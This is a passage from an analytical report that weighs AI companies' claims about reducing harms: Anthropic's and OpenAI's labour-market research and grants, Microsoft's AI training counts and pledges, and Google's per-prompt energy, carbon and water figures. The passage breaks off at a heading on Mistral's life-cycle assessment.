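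Anthropic releases much of the underlying data. Handa and colleagues put their dataset online for anyone to download, and Anthropic runs a public dashboard covering hundreds of occupations and every US state. The June edition included more detailed monthly figures. According to Annamalai and colleagues, in August 2026 the company presented a pilot in which outside researchers studied Claude usage data, and it published summaries of the resulting groups of conversations. Outsiders can therefore recalculate many of the published results, but they cannot check Claude's sorting against the original conversations.

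### What usage data cannot show

Usage records can't show whether anyone has lost a job. Two advertising agencies might each employ ten copywriters. One dismisses four of them, and the remaining six use Claude to produce as much as before. The other keeps all ten and uses Claude to take on more clients. Anthropic would see more use of Claude for copywriting in both cases and could not tell which agency had cut jobs.

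The company also can't see how people use its competitors' products. If the copywriters switched to ChatGPT, Claude's figures would show a drop in copywriting even if AI was doing as much of it as before. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what people do with Claude's answers, and that O*NET's fixed descriptions leave out tasks and jobs that AI might create.

Anthropic has tried to fill some of these gaps with other methods. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They found that junior technical posts made up a smaller share of its hiring as its use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew quickly. By August 2026 the agents' interactive hours outnumbered the employees' by six to one. Managers were putting more weight on judgement and autonomy in hiring, and less on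 technical expertise.

Anthropic is one unusual firm, and a smaller share of junior posts doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them if the company is growing. But the result links AI use to hiring at the same employer, which the Index doesn't do. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing an awkward result about itself.

Anthropic's economists have also built a model of the American economy in 2030, described in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range if AI leaves growth unchanged or roughly doubles it. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than any economy has ever had. The public can enter their own assumptions and see the results. The model is useful for planning, but its results depend on the assumptions and are not evidence that a harm has occurred.

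### Anthropic's grants and the $350 million pledge

Anthropic (2025) launched its Economic Futures Program in June 2025 to support research and policy proposals on AI's effects on work. Its first grants to academics were worth between $10,000 and $50,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025). A year later, Anthropic pledged roughly $350 million, with $200 million for research and $150 million for fellowships.

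Anthropic reports its research funding on its own site, in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The fund's purpose includes finding ways to "minimize the harm that AI-driven disruption could cause", which is very close to the wording of 6d. The fund's five priorities are how employers introduce AI, help for people changing jobs, income support, ways to give workers a share in AI's gains, and public investment.

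Anthropic mainly wants to fund projects of $5 million to $30 million, so the whole fund would pay for between seven and 40 of them. It wants randomised trials and large pilots. One suggestion is a "fire drill" in which an American state rapidly expands promising retraining programmes to find out whether they would still work during a sudden wave of job losses. Other suggestions include guaranteed jobs for displaced workers and long-term unconditional incomes. Research and investment are hard to separate in pilots like these, because participants would receive real jobs or money while economists studied the results.

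The new fund won't directly support anything under $1 million, 20 times the largest grant in the original programme, and individuals can't apply on their own behalf. Anthropic says many small grants were hard to manage. Large trials can answer questions that small studies can't, but the change excludes an economist working alone on a modest and perhaps unwelcome idea.

In its agenda, the company doesn't name any grantees or say who will choose them. It was still inviting proposals in July 2026, so at that point it had committed the $200 million but not paid it. Outsiders could track the money if the company published a list of grants with dates, amounts and the names of the people who chose the grantees.

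The fellowship scheme, Claude Corps, is a different kind of project. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that the company will donate $150 million to place coaches in American charities. *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits* (Cabili, 2026) adds that 1,000 fellows will spend a year at more than 400 organisations, which works out at $150,000 per fellow. The scheme may well help charities and give the fellows useful experience. But helping an organisation adopt AI is a benefit claim, and it also introduces the organisation to Anthropic's product. The headline of Gamboa's article includes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". For question 6d, it seems right to count the $200 million and leave out the $150 million.

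### OpenAI's estimates of which jobs are at risk

In OpenAI's best-known economic study, from 2023, Eloundou and colleagues estimated how far language models could affect each occupation. According to Handa and colleagues, the study concluded that software built on these models could one day automate around half of all tasks in the economy. Many later studies of exposure, including the Index, build on this approach.

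OpenAI itself now argues that exposure to AI is a poor guide to who will lose work. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026) considers, in addition to exposure, whether the work still needs a person because of the law, physical demands or a relationship of trust. Court reporters, for example, are highly exposed, but in most places the law requires a human to certify the transcript. Richmond also considers whether demand will grow when AI makes a service cheaper.

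The same technology can shrink one occupation and expand another, depending on how much demand rises when prices fall. In a simplified example, AI cuts both the price of a service and the labour needed for each unit of it by 10%. If customers then buy 4% more, the number of workers needed falls by about 6% (0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936). If they buy 16% more, it rises by about 4% (0.90 × 1.16 = 1.044).

Richmond applied the framework to more than 900 occupations, which cover almost all American jobs:

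| Group | Share of jobs | What puts an occupation in it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, and no clear growth in demand to compensate |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | High exposure, but a person remains necessary; employment may still fall |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, and enough extra demand as costs fall |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No single outcome stands out |

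About 27 million jobs are in the higher-risk group. Richmond says these are a map of where pressure may appear first, "not job-loss forecasts". A government could use it to decide which occupations to watch or where to offer retraining, so the study is relevant to 6d.

The weakness is in the inputs, because Richmond relied on one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.4, to judge how far each occupation needs a person and how much demand would respond to a lower price. He describes the demand estimates as rough but largely consistent with published research. For teachers, however, the model's estimates range from 0.3 to 0.45, while the published estimate he cites is 0.72. An error of that size could move an occupation from one group to another.

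Richmond also compared the groups with data on actual use and found that people use ChatGPT about three times as much in the higher-risk jobs as in those under less immediate pressure. This supports the idea that change will reach the higher-risk jobs first, but it has the same limitation as the Index, because heavy use is compatible with either dismissals or more output.

OpenAI has published studies regularly since then. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), by OpenAI's economists, looks at people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. *Work at the Frontier*, written with the freelance marketplace Upwork, covers shifts in demand for freelancers, the group in which earlier researchers had found some of the clearest losses. OpenAI's summary emphasises new combinations of skills and larger budgets for AI-related projects, but freelance writers would also want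 to know how many commissions had disappeared.

OpenAI has also begun to release data. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (October 2026) lets researchers download figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and compare them with other economic statistics. Releases like this one and the Index would be good answers to question 20 in the OECD's newer form, which covers this kind of data.

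### The OpenAI Economic Research Exchange

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange to support "credible, independent evidence" on AI's economic effects. Its call for proposals includes questions about displacement, who is not benefiting from AI, and the market power of large firms.

OpenAI (2026) offers each project a grant of $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. Researchers get access to approved usage data, but not to the conversations themselves. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and produce at least one written output.

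OpenAI has since named the first group, 19 researchers working on 14 projects. They include Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley, and Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, who has studied the adoption of ChatGPT in Denmark. A six-month project would receive $70,000, so 14 of them would cost just under $1 million. The data is probably worth more to the researchers than the money, since they couldn't buy it elsewhere.

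Outsiders know who received OpenAI's support and on what terms, but they don't yet know this about Anthropic's much larger fund. They know less about who chose OpenAI's projects. OpenAI published selection criteria, including rigour, feasibility and relevance to its own team's priorities, but it named no independent panel.

The terms for publication are more worrying. OpenAI promises researchers independence in designing and analysing their studies, but requires them to coordinate publication through an agreed company review for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A privacy check is reasonable when a study uses customers' data, but "appropriate context" is vague enough that a company could use it to ask for a softer conclusion or to delay a paper until it would attract less attention. OpenAI could remove most of this doubt by limiting its review to privacy and factual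 errors and setting a deadline after which researchers may publish anyway.

### Whether funding affects the findings

The clearest evidence on how company funding affects research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Standard checks of the studies' quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can cause such a difference without falsifying anything, by choosing a convenient question or comparison or by not publishing a disappointing result.

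Company research on the economics of AI can be hard to tell from independent work. In August 2026, OpenAI published a 69-page study of how businesses use ChatGPT. Three of the five authors were OpenAI employees, and the other two were academics, David Holtz of Columbia Business School and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, pointed out that OpenAI had paid both academics as contractors. OpenAI also lists Tambe as one of its part-time economists in residence.

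OpenAI disclosed the payments in a footnote on the first page, but a reader who saw only the university names could easily have taken the study for outside confirmation. The study also reported a result that doesn't help OpenAI sell ChatGPT. After adjusting for other factors, it found no meaningful association between a company's revenue per employee and how much its staff used ChatGPT. As Forlini notes, however, the revenue figures dated from before the employees started using it, so the study couldn't show whether ChatGPT had raised revenue.

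Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises reporting by WIRED. At least one other member of his team had left. WIRED's anonymous sources thought OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses.

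OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its chief economist, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but must "take agency for the outcomes" as the leading company putting AI into the world.

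The publications since then partly support OpenAI, because a company trying to hide the subject would be unlikely to put 18% of American jobs in a category called high automation risk. But nobody outside the company can see which studies it stopped or rewrote, and its reporting structure is also a problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, also drawing on WIRED, reports that the chief economist answered to the head of global affairs, whose job includes the company's political interests. OpenAI's own economists have written, in *The "How" and "Why"*, that a small team inside an AI laboratory can't be the only source of truth.

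The same applies to Anthropic. Everyone who wrote the first Index paper worked there, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. These press accounts don't report comparable departures from its economics team, but that doesn't make the team independent. Anthropic may also have an incentive to exaggerate harms. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a great deal of office work, and such warnings also advertise how capable the product is. eWeek reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Sacks had his own political reasons for saying so, but Anthropic's research could still exaggerate harms as well as understate them.

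Anthropic has the larger budget, and its $200 million fund could support many of the economists who would otherwise review the company's work independently. Both companies could list each study publicly when it begins, so that outsiders would notice if it was never published.

### What independent studies found about young workers

Independent researchers have focused on young workers, because employers may find junior tasks easiest to hand to AI. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find a general loss of jobs, and their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall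 in total headcount.

American payroll data for 2026 fit this pattern. The technology newsletter Platformer reports figures from the payroll company ADP showing that early-career jobs shrank by 2.7% during the year, while jobs for people aged 35 to 40 grew by 1.6%. The difference between occupations was much smaller, as jobs fell by 0.5% in the most exposed occupations and rose by 0.2% in the least exposed. Job advertisements for software developers had risen by 15% since the launch of Claude Code, but senior posts accounted for 71% of the increase.

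Canadian data are the main reason for caution about blaming AI for the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, must explain part of the decline. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

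The studies may be consistent with one another. If an employer stops recruiting juniors but keeps its existing staff, a gap in employment among young workers will appear long before total employment changes. The evidence for such a gap is fairly strong in the United States and France, but how much of it AI caused is uncertain.

All of these findings required data on who had a job, which chatbot records alone can't provide. But the two kinds of data are more informative together. In an earlier paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those in which they mostly use it to augment their own work. They found that the losses among young workers were concentrated in the first group. This is probably the best evidence that Anthropic's data has been useful to anyone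 outside the company.

### When studying a harm reduces it

Anthropic says it publishes the Index early so that researchers and policymakers have time to prepare. So far, the decisions that can be traced to the research have mostly been to write proposals or do more research. Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework in June 2026 and then designed its fund to test the framework's ideas. OpenAI has published a set of policy ideas called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Neither company has identified a law, a public programme or a change to its own products that resulted from its findings on jobs.

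Product decisions deserve more attention because the companies control them directly. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared how people used different versions of Claude to write blog posts and articles. The typical conversation in the chat products had 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session had a single human instruction. People delegated more in Claude Code even when both products used the same class of model, and Anthropic concluded that the product probably mattered more than the model.

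So the amount of automation depends partly on how Anthropic designs its software. The company could use this finding to test whether a different design keeps people more involved without making the product less useful, or whether junior staff learn more from one version than another. It would then be reporting research that led to changes. But it has a commercial reason not to do this, since many customers pay for Claude Code because it needs so little attention.

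| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Strong for the Index and research fund; weak for the fellowships | Strong for the jobs framework; mixed for studies of business adoption |
| Scale | $200 million pledged for research | Just under $1 million for the Exchange, if projects last six months |
| Additionality | High for usage data; unknown for the fund | High for usage data; moderate for the Exchange |
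| Result | Data that outside economists have used; no harm shown to have fallen | Published estimates and data; no harm shown to have fallen |
| Checkability | Data open, conversations closed; grantees and selectors not named | Data open, conversations closed; grantees named, but publication subject to review |
| Continuity | Repeated since 2025, with changes of method | Frequent studies, but few repeated measures |

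Forlini reports that investors expected Anthropic's annualized revenue to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026. The $200 million is about 0.2% of one year's revenue at that rate, and the company may spend it over several years. It is still a very large budget for economic research, and could pay for trials of income support or retraining that few universities could afford. OpenAI's Exchange is small both relative to revenue and as a research budget, although the total for its cash grants excludes the cost of its own economists.

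The usage data is the companies' clearest addition to the research, because nobody else could have released it. It is less certain how much the grants add. Several members of OpenAI's first group were established economists who would surely have studied something important anyway, and the company contributed by giving them better data. How much Anthropic's fund adds will depend on whether it pays for trials that governments and foundations had turned down or ones they would have funded themselves.

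Anthropic publishes its reports regularly, but their results are hard to compare over time. It has reported the split between automation and augmentation since the first edition, but its customers have moved between products and its sampling has changed. Anthropic could fix much of this problem by calculating one or two measures with both the old and the new method whenever it makes a change, as statistical offices do when they revise a price index. Readers could then tell whether a shift in the split came from people delegating more of their work or from the change in method.

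## Programmes that train workers in AI skills

Training might help workers whose jobs AI threatens find other work, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all offer it to the public. In its 2025 answer to question 6d, Microsoft reported that its Skills for Social Impact programme had "trained over 14 million people in digital and AI skills". To judge whether this reduced any harm, readers need to know what Microsoft means by "trained" and whether such courses help people keep or find work.

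### How Microsoft counts the people it has trained

Microsoft doesn't define the word in its answer. The figure probably comes from Microsoft's (2024) summary of its social programmes, which lists "14.1 million people trained and certified with digital skills". Microsoft puts this number under a heading about AI, but digital skills are a wider category, so some of these people may have taken courses that had little to do with AI.

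The company has also published several other totals, with different wording:

| Microsoft's description | Number of people | Period given |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to "access digital skills" | More than 80 million | Since 2020 |
| "Trained and certified" in digital skills | More than 23 million | One year |
| "Trained and certified with digital skills" | 14.1 million | None |
| Helped to "train and certify" through Skills for Jobs | More than 12 million | None |

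The 23 million figure appears in Microsoft's *Accelerating Sustainability with AI 2025* (2025), the playbook that the company summarised for the OECD, and comes from a blog post by two Microsoft managers, Jorgensen and Currie. The first and last rows are from Microsoft's *Empowering the global workforce*. The 23 million may cover the whole company and the 14 million only its charitable programmes, but Microsoft does not explain the difference in either the playbook or its OECD answer.

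"Trained and certified" suggests that everyone counted finished a course, but the total could also combine people who took a course with people who earned a certificate. A certificate may mean passing a demanding technical exam or only finishing an introductory online course.

Some of Microsoft's teaching is very brief. *Microsoft Makes History with Record Number of AI Learners Online* (The Letter Two, 2025) reports that more than 120,000 people set a Guinness world record in April 2025 by taking part in a single online lesson on using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A company that counts attendance at such a lesson as training can add more than 100,000 people to its total in a day.

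When companies and charities run courses together, each can count the same learners, and anyone who adds up their totals will count those people twice. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN telecommunications agency, ITU, gives a figure of 14 million people trained for Passport to Earning, a scheme run by the UN children's agency, UNICEF. This matches Microsoft's number, though that may be a coincidence.

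The figure most plausibly means that 14 million people finished some kind of course and that many received a certificate. It doesn't imply that they found jobs. Tech.co's *Microsoft to Train 1 Million People for AI Tech Jobs* reports Microsoft's statement that Get On, its British programme, had trained over one million people and helped more than 30,000 of them, about 3%, secure careers in technology. Many of the others were probably not looking for such a career, so the low share doesn't mean the programme failed, but it shows that the number of people trained can be much larger than the number who find jobs.

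### Elevate and its changing target

Microsoft's current programme, Elevate, succeeded its philanthropic arm. At the launch in July 2025, Microsoft (2025) pledged more than $4 billion over five years to schools, colleges and nonprofits. The sum combines cash with AI and cloud technology, but Microsoft didn't say how much of each. The split matters because software valued at $1 million may cost Microsoft much less than that to provide, and recipients can't use it to pay teachers' wages.

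The company also promised to help 20 million people earn an AI credential. It has since described this target in three ways:

| When | What 20 million people will get | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | An "in-demand AI skilling credential" | Within two years |
| February 2026 | An AI credential | 2028 |
| Later in 2026 | "Upskilling opportunities" | 2030 |

The second version is from Smith and Crampton, in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, a post by Microsoft's president and its head of responsible AI. The third is from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), where the company says it "aims to reach" these people. Reaching someone with an opportunity is much easier than helping them earn a credential, so the later target is also weaker.

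This could be careless editing. A writer may have confused the credentials goal with a separate one Microsoft set in December 2025, to give 20 million people in India essential AI skills by 2030. But Microsoft's web page *Growing access to digital skills* is also unclear, because it promises the credentials "in the next two years" without saying when the two years began.

Where Microsoft gives the newest version of the target, it doesn't report progress towards the 20 million. Smith and Crampton give a count for one country, 5.6 million people trained in India during 2025, but again they don't say what the training consisted of or what happened afterwards. On another page, Microsoft lists the $4 billion pledge under the heading "Our impact", although a pledge is only an input.

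Other companies have made similar pledges. In August 2025, Google promised American universities and nonprofits $1 billion over three years, including cloud credits and free access to paid AI tools as well as cash. Amazon promised in 2023 to provide free AI training to two million people by 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI set a target of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. Amazon's and OpenAI's targets, like Microsoft's, are numbers of people taught or certified, so a company could meet them even if none of those people found work.

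### Why trainees need a comparison group

Even a count of trainees who found jobs would not show how much the training helped, because people often enrol just after losing work, when their earnings are unusually low, and most would recover to some extent without help.

Suppose that 2,000 laid-off office workers apply for a course with 1,000 places, and that the organisers draw lots. These figures are invented:

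| Average earnings per quarter | Won a place | Did not win a place |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of application | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| One year later | $8,000 | $7,400 |
| Increase | $5,000 | $4,400 |

A company that tracked only its trainees would report that their earnings rose by $5,000 a quarter, but the course caused only $600 of that rise, and the other $4,400 would have come without it as earnings recovered. This bias is largest in programmes for displaced workers, the group that matters most for question 6d, because their earnings have the furthest to recover.

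### Randomised trials of sector-based training

The most encouraging evidence comes from American programmes that prepare people for jobs in a particular industry, such as information technology or health care. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised evaluations of these programmes for low-wage workers and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training, mainly because participants moved into better-paid occupations and industries.

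The gains also seem to last. They persisted in the evaluations with longer follow-up, according to *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

Staff screen applicants, teach technical and social skills, and provide support services, which makes these programmes expensive. One of the trials, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people with four providers between 2011 and 2013, according to MDRC, the research organisation that evaluated it. The providers spent between $5,200 and $6,700 per participant.

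The results also depended heavily on who ran the programme. Per Scholas, the provider with the most experience of sector-based training, achieved large and consistent gains. Two providers new to this kind of training had promising but less consistent results, which were better for people who enrolled later. The fourth provider produced no gains. A company therefore can't assume that its own scheme works just because it copies the methods of the best ones.

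There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI. Screening selects people who are likely to complete the course and suit the job, so the average applicant might gain less. The trials also involved low-wage workers moving into better-paid work, whereas AI may threaten people who already earn good salaries. A well-paid translator who retrains may be trying to limit a loss of income, and may not find a better-paid industry that will hire her.

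### General retraining and workers exposed to AI

Evidence on broader public retraining is weaker. The US Department of Labor commissioned a large randomised trial of its main programmes for adults and displaced workers, and the final results were published in 2017. Researchers assigned jobseekers in 28 areas to one of three groups. The first could receive only basic services, the second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get both of these and money for training. Over 30 months, one-to-one help raised earnings, but the offer of training money didn't raise them further. Many people who weren't offered the money found training elsewhere, so the trial shows little about the value of training compared with none. It does show that paying for more courses may add less than the number of trainees suggests.

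*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about the programmes that replaced these, and looks directly at exposure to AI. It uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees' earnings with those of similar people who had received only help with their job search.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* reports that trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned more than the comparison group, but gained 25% less than trainees from less exposed occupations. Among exposed workers, those who aimed for jobs that use AI intensively gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Hyman and colleagues estimated that between 25% and 40% of occupations were "AI retrainable", meaning that their workers received higher pay for moving into more AI-intensive work.

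In a later version, Hyman and colleagues extended the data to 2024 and to 1.9 million training periods. The gains for workers from highly exposed occupations grew from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and to a smaller extent to courses that teach skills which complement AI.

That explanation matters for the companies because their programmes mostly teach people to use AI. The evidence suggests that an accounts clerk whose employer is automating invoices would benefit more from a course leading to a job less exposed to AI than from a certificate in writing prompts. AI skills may still help the clerk, particularly if they lead to a different role, but the study gives little support for treating them as the main remedy.

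Some of the $3,000 gain may also be due to trainees' greater determination or savings, because Hyman and colleagues matched people on their recorded characteristics and did not assign them by lottery. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the earlier randomised trial found no extra gain from training money, although the two studies covered different years and made different comparisons.

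In the first version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues found that the positive results came from the most recent years, when employers were struggling to fill vacancies. A programme that works when vacancies are plentiful may do much less if AI causes many people to lose similar jobs at once.

### The case for teaching millions of people a little

Companies can reasonably argue that intensive courses will never reach enough people. If AI changes the work of most office staff, a scheme with a few thousand places would be far too small. Jorgensen and Currie say Microsoft wants everyone to have the chance to succeed in a world where using AI is commonplace.

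A short online course could produce the same total earnings gain as intensive training for the same budget, even if each participant gained far less. Suppose a company has $6 million. At $6,000 each, roughly what WorkAdvance cost, it could train 1,000 people intensively. If each then earned an extra $3,000 a year, the total gain would be $3 million a year. At $20 each, the same budget would pay for 300,000 people to take a short online course, and they would need to gain only $10 a year on average to match that total.

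Nobody could tell a gain of $10 from no gain, because earnings vary so much from person to person that a trial would need tens of millions of participants. The benefits might also go mostly to students and professionals in secure jobs, in which case the course belongs under question 7a.

A company could combine the two approaches by using a short course to find people who want to change occupation and then paying for some of them to take a longer one. Elevate might be able to do this through the community colleges it supports. In Washington State, Microsoft (2025) promised AI training across all 34 community and technical colleges, along with cash grants to help educators use AI in their teaching. Colleges that already teach nursing or electrical work could help a displaced clerk more than an AI course alone, but the grants are not for extra places on those programmes.

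### Training as a way to find customers

A course on Copilot teaches a skill and also introduces the learner to a Microsoft product. The trade publication Cloud Wars wrote approvingly that the company's goal was to help people thrive with AI while making sure they did so with Microsoft software. The structure of Elevate strengthens the objection that such training serves Microsoft's commercial interests, because the unit handles both the company's donations to schools and nonprofits and its sales to them, and can give a college free software one year and sell it a subscription the next.

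Microsoft is open about this structure and promises to reinvest a share of the unit's profits in nonprofit programmes, but doesn't say how large a share. Jorgensen and Currie answer the wider objection by saying the company's training is "not just about technology adoption, it's about people development".

An AI company's training programme can benefit both the company and the workers it trains. An office worker who learns Excel benefits even though Microsoft sells Excel, and training people on software that employers don't use would be pointless. A commercial motive also makes a programme more likely to survive a change of management. But a company that earns money when people use AI has little reason to advise workers to leave an exposed occupation for one where AI matters less. Such moves account for most of the recent gains that Hyman and colleagues found.

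Microsoft launched Elevate a week after layoffs, which also drew attention to its own staff. The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B* reported that the new unit would have about 300 employees. The workers Microsoft had just dismissed would have been an obvious group to follow, because the company knew their occupations and previous pay.

### The six tests and the missing figures

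| Test | Microsoft's training programmes |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Partial: the courses teach AI skills to the public, with no stated focus on workers at risk |
| Scale | Very large in people; small per person |
| Additionality | Unknown: no comparison group |
| Result | Mostly counts of people trained; one British figure for careers |
| Checkability | Weak: "trained" has no definition, and the $4 billion has no split between cash and technology |
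| Continuity | Weak: the wording, deadline and programme names have changed |

If Microsoft spent all $4 billion on the 20 million credentials, it would have $200 for each, about 3% to 4% of the cost of a WorkAdvance place. That would pay for an online course but not for months of teaching and personal support. The actual amount will be lower, because the money also supports schools and nonprofits in other ways.

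It is also unclear whether the pledge increased Microsoft's giving. The $4 billion averages $800 million a year. Microsoft reported $4.7 billion to the OECD for a single year, but that figure isn't comparable because it included discounts. Smith and Crampton reported more than $2 billion in one year for technology and skills programmes in poorer regions, but this figure also includes discounts, along with grants, donated technology and training. A table of cash alone for each year would show whether the company is giving more or less.

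Microsoft could start by publishing how many different people enrolled in its training, finished it, earned a certificate and found or changed jobs. It could also report how many were unemployed or in occupations highly exposed to AI when they enrolled. These numbers would show whether the programme reaches people at risk, though not whether it helps them.

Microsoft could use LinkedIn to test how its training affects employment. It owns the network, which already works with Elevate and holds many members' job histories. With members' consent, Microsoft could offer a funded training place to a random half of those in threatened occupations and compare both groups' employment two years later. It would need a survey or official earnings records to compare pay, which profiles rarely show. It could also test AI courses against training for less exposed work, which would address the main doubt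 about its present approach.

A similar comparison would help with the objection about customers. If Microsoft offered Elevate's support to some colleges a year before others, it could publish the effects on both students' employment and the colleges' spending on its products. Higher spending wouldn't by itself prove that the training was useless, but it would suggest that Microsoft was the main beneficiary if employment didn't change.

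When it launched Elevate, Microsoft said that its AI Economy Institute was sponsoring academic research on what AI skills and short credentials are worth in the job market, and that the institute's findings would inform its training programmes. A useful study would compare people who earned a credential with similar people who didn't, and report results separately for those whose jobs were at risk.

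## Google's and Mistral's measurements of energy, carbon and water

When Google answered question 6d in April 2025, it cited a paper on the emissions of its AI chips but gave no figures for the electricity and water its products use or the carbon they emit. That summer, Google and the French developer Mistral AI both published such figures. Google measured a typical text prompt to Gemini, its AI assistant, while Mistral assessed a whole language model, including its training. Google puts the emissions from one answer at 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide and Mistral at 1.14 grams, 38 times as much. The two companies counted different things, so readers can't tell from these figures which model is cleaner.

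### What Google counted

Most earlier estimates started from assumptions about hardware and usage. The best known came from the researcher Alex de Vries in 2023. According to Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026), he divided another firm's estimate of the electricity used by the servers behind early ChatGPT, 564 megawatt-hours a day, by an estimated 195 million daily requests. This gave 2.9 watt-hours (Wh) per request, the amount a television uses in less than two minutes.

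Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, replaced such assumptions with measurements, which they could do because they work for Google. They listed every model behind the Gemini app, including those that sort and rank prompts, and identified the machines running them. They then recorded the power these machines drew over at least a day and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For May 2025 they arrived at 0.24 Wh for the median prompt:

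| Component | Energy | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 0.14 Wh | The specialised chips that run the model |
| Host machines | 0.06 Wh | The ordinary processors and memory that support those chips |
| Idle capacity | 0.02 Wh | Machines that Google keeps ready for surges and breakdowns |
| Overhead | 0.02 Wh | Cooling, power conversion and other losses in the data centre |

Many other researchers count only the accelerators and test them under ideal conditions. When Elsworth and colleagues did the same with the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Google's wider measurement boundary makes its figure 2.4 times as high, and the company deserves credit for choosing it.

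Google left internet connections outside its data centres, users' devices, data storage and model training out of its measurements. It also measured only text prompts, although Gemini can produce images and video.

Elsworth and colleagues calculated carbon and water from the energy figure. For carbon, they multiplied 0.24 Wh by 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's 2024 average after subtracting its clean power purchases, which gives 0.023 grams. They added 0.010 grams, mainly for making the hardware, and rounded the total to 0.03. For water, they left out the overhead and multiplied the remaining 0.22 Wh by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average that Google's data centres evaporate. With unrounded inputs, the result is 0.26 millilitres, or about five drops.

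### The median prompt and the 33-fold fall

To find a median, Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models and ranks the models from lowest to highest. It then counts prompts up the list until it reaches half of the total, and publishes the average for the model at that point. The usual method is to rank every prompt by its own energy use and take the middle one.

Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, and these outliers vary a lot over time. A median is a sensible way to describe typical use, but it would stay the same even if the models above the halfway point used ten times as much energy.

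The median in Google's method can also fall suddenly when the mix of models changes. Suppose a company has a large model that uses 8 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.25 Wh. If the large model handles 60% of prompts, the median is 8 Wh. If its share drops to 40%, the median becomes 0.25 Wh, a 32-fold drop, while the average falls by about a third, from 4.9 to 3.35 Wh.

These numbers are invented, but the point they illustrate matters for Google's claim that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The better models include small ones, such as Gemini Flash, that Google trained with the help of its larger ones. Some of the fall may therefore come from giving ordinary prompts to a smaller model. That saves electricity, but readers would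 need the average as well as the median to know how much Google saved per prompt overall.

The claim also implies that the median Gemini prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, nearly three times de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT. Some outside estimates that look far too high today may have been reasonable when researchers made them.

Carbon emissions per prompt fell even further, by a factor of 44, because Google also increased its purchases of clean power.

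### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

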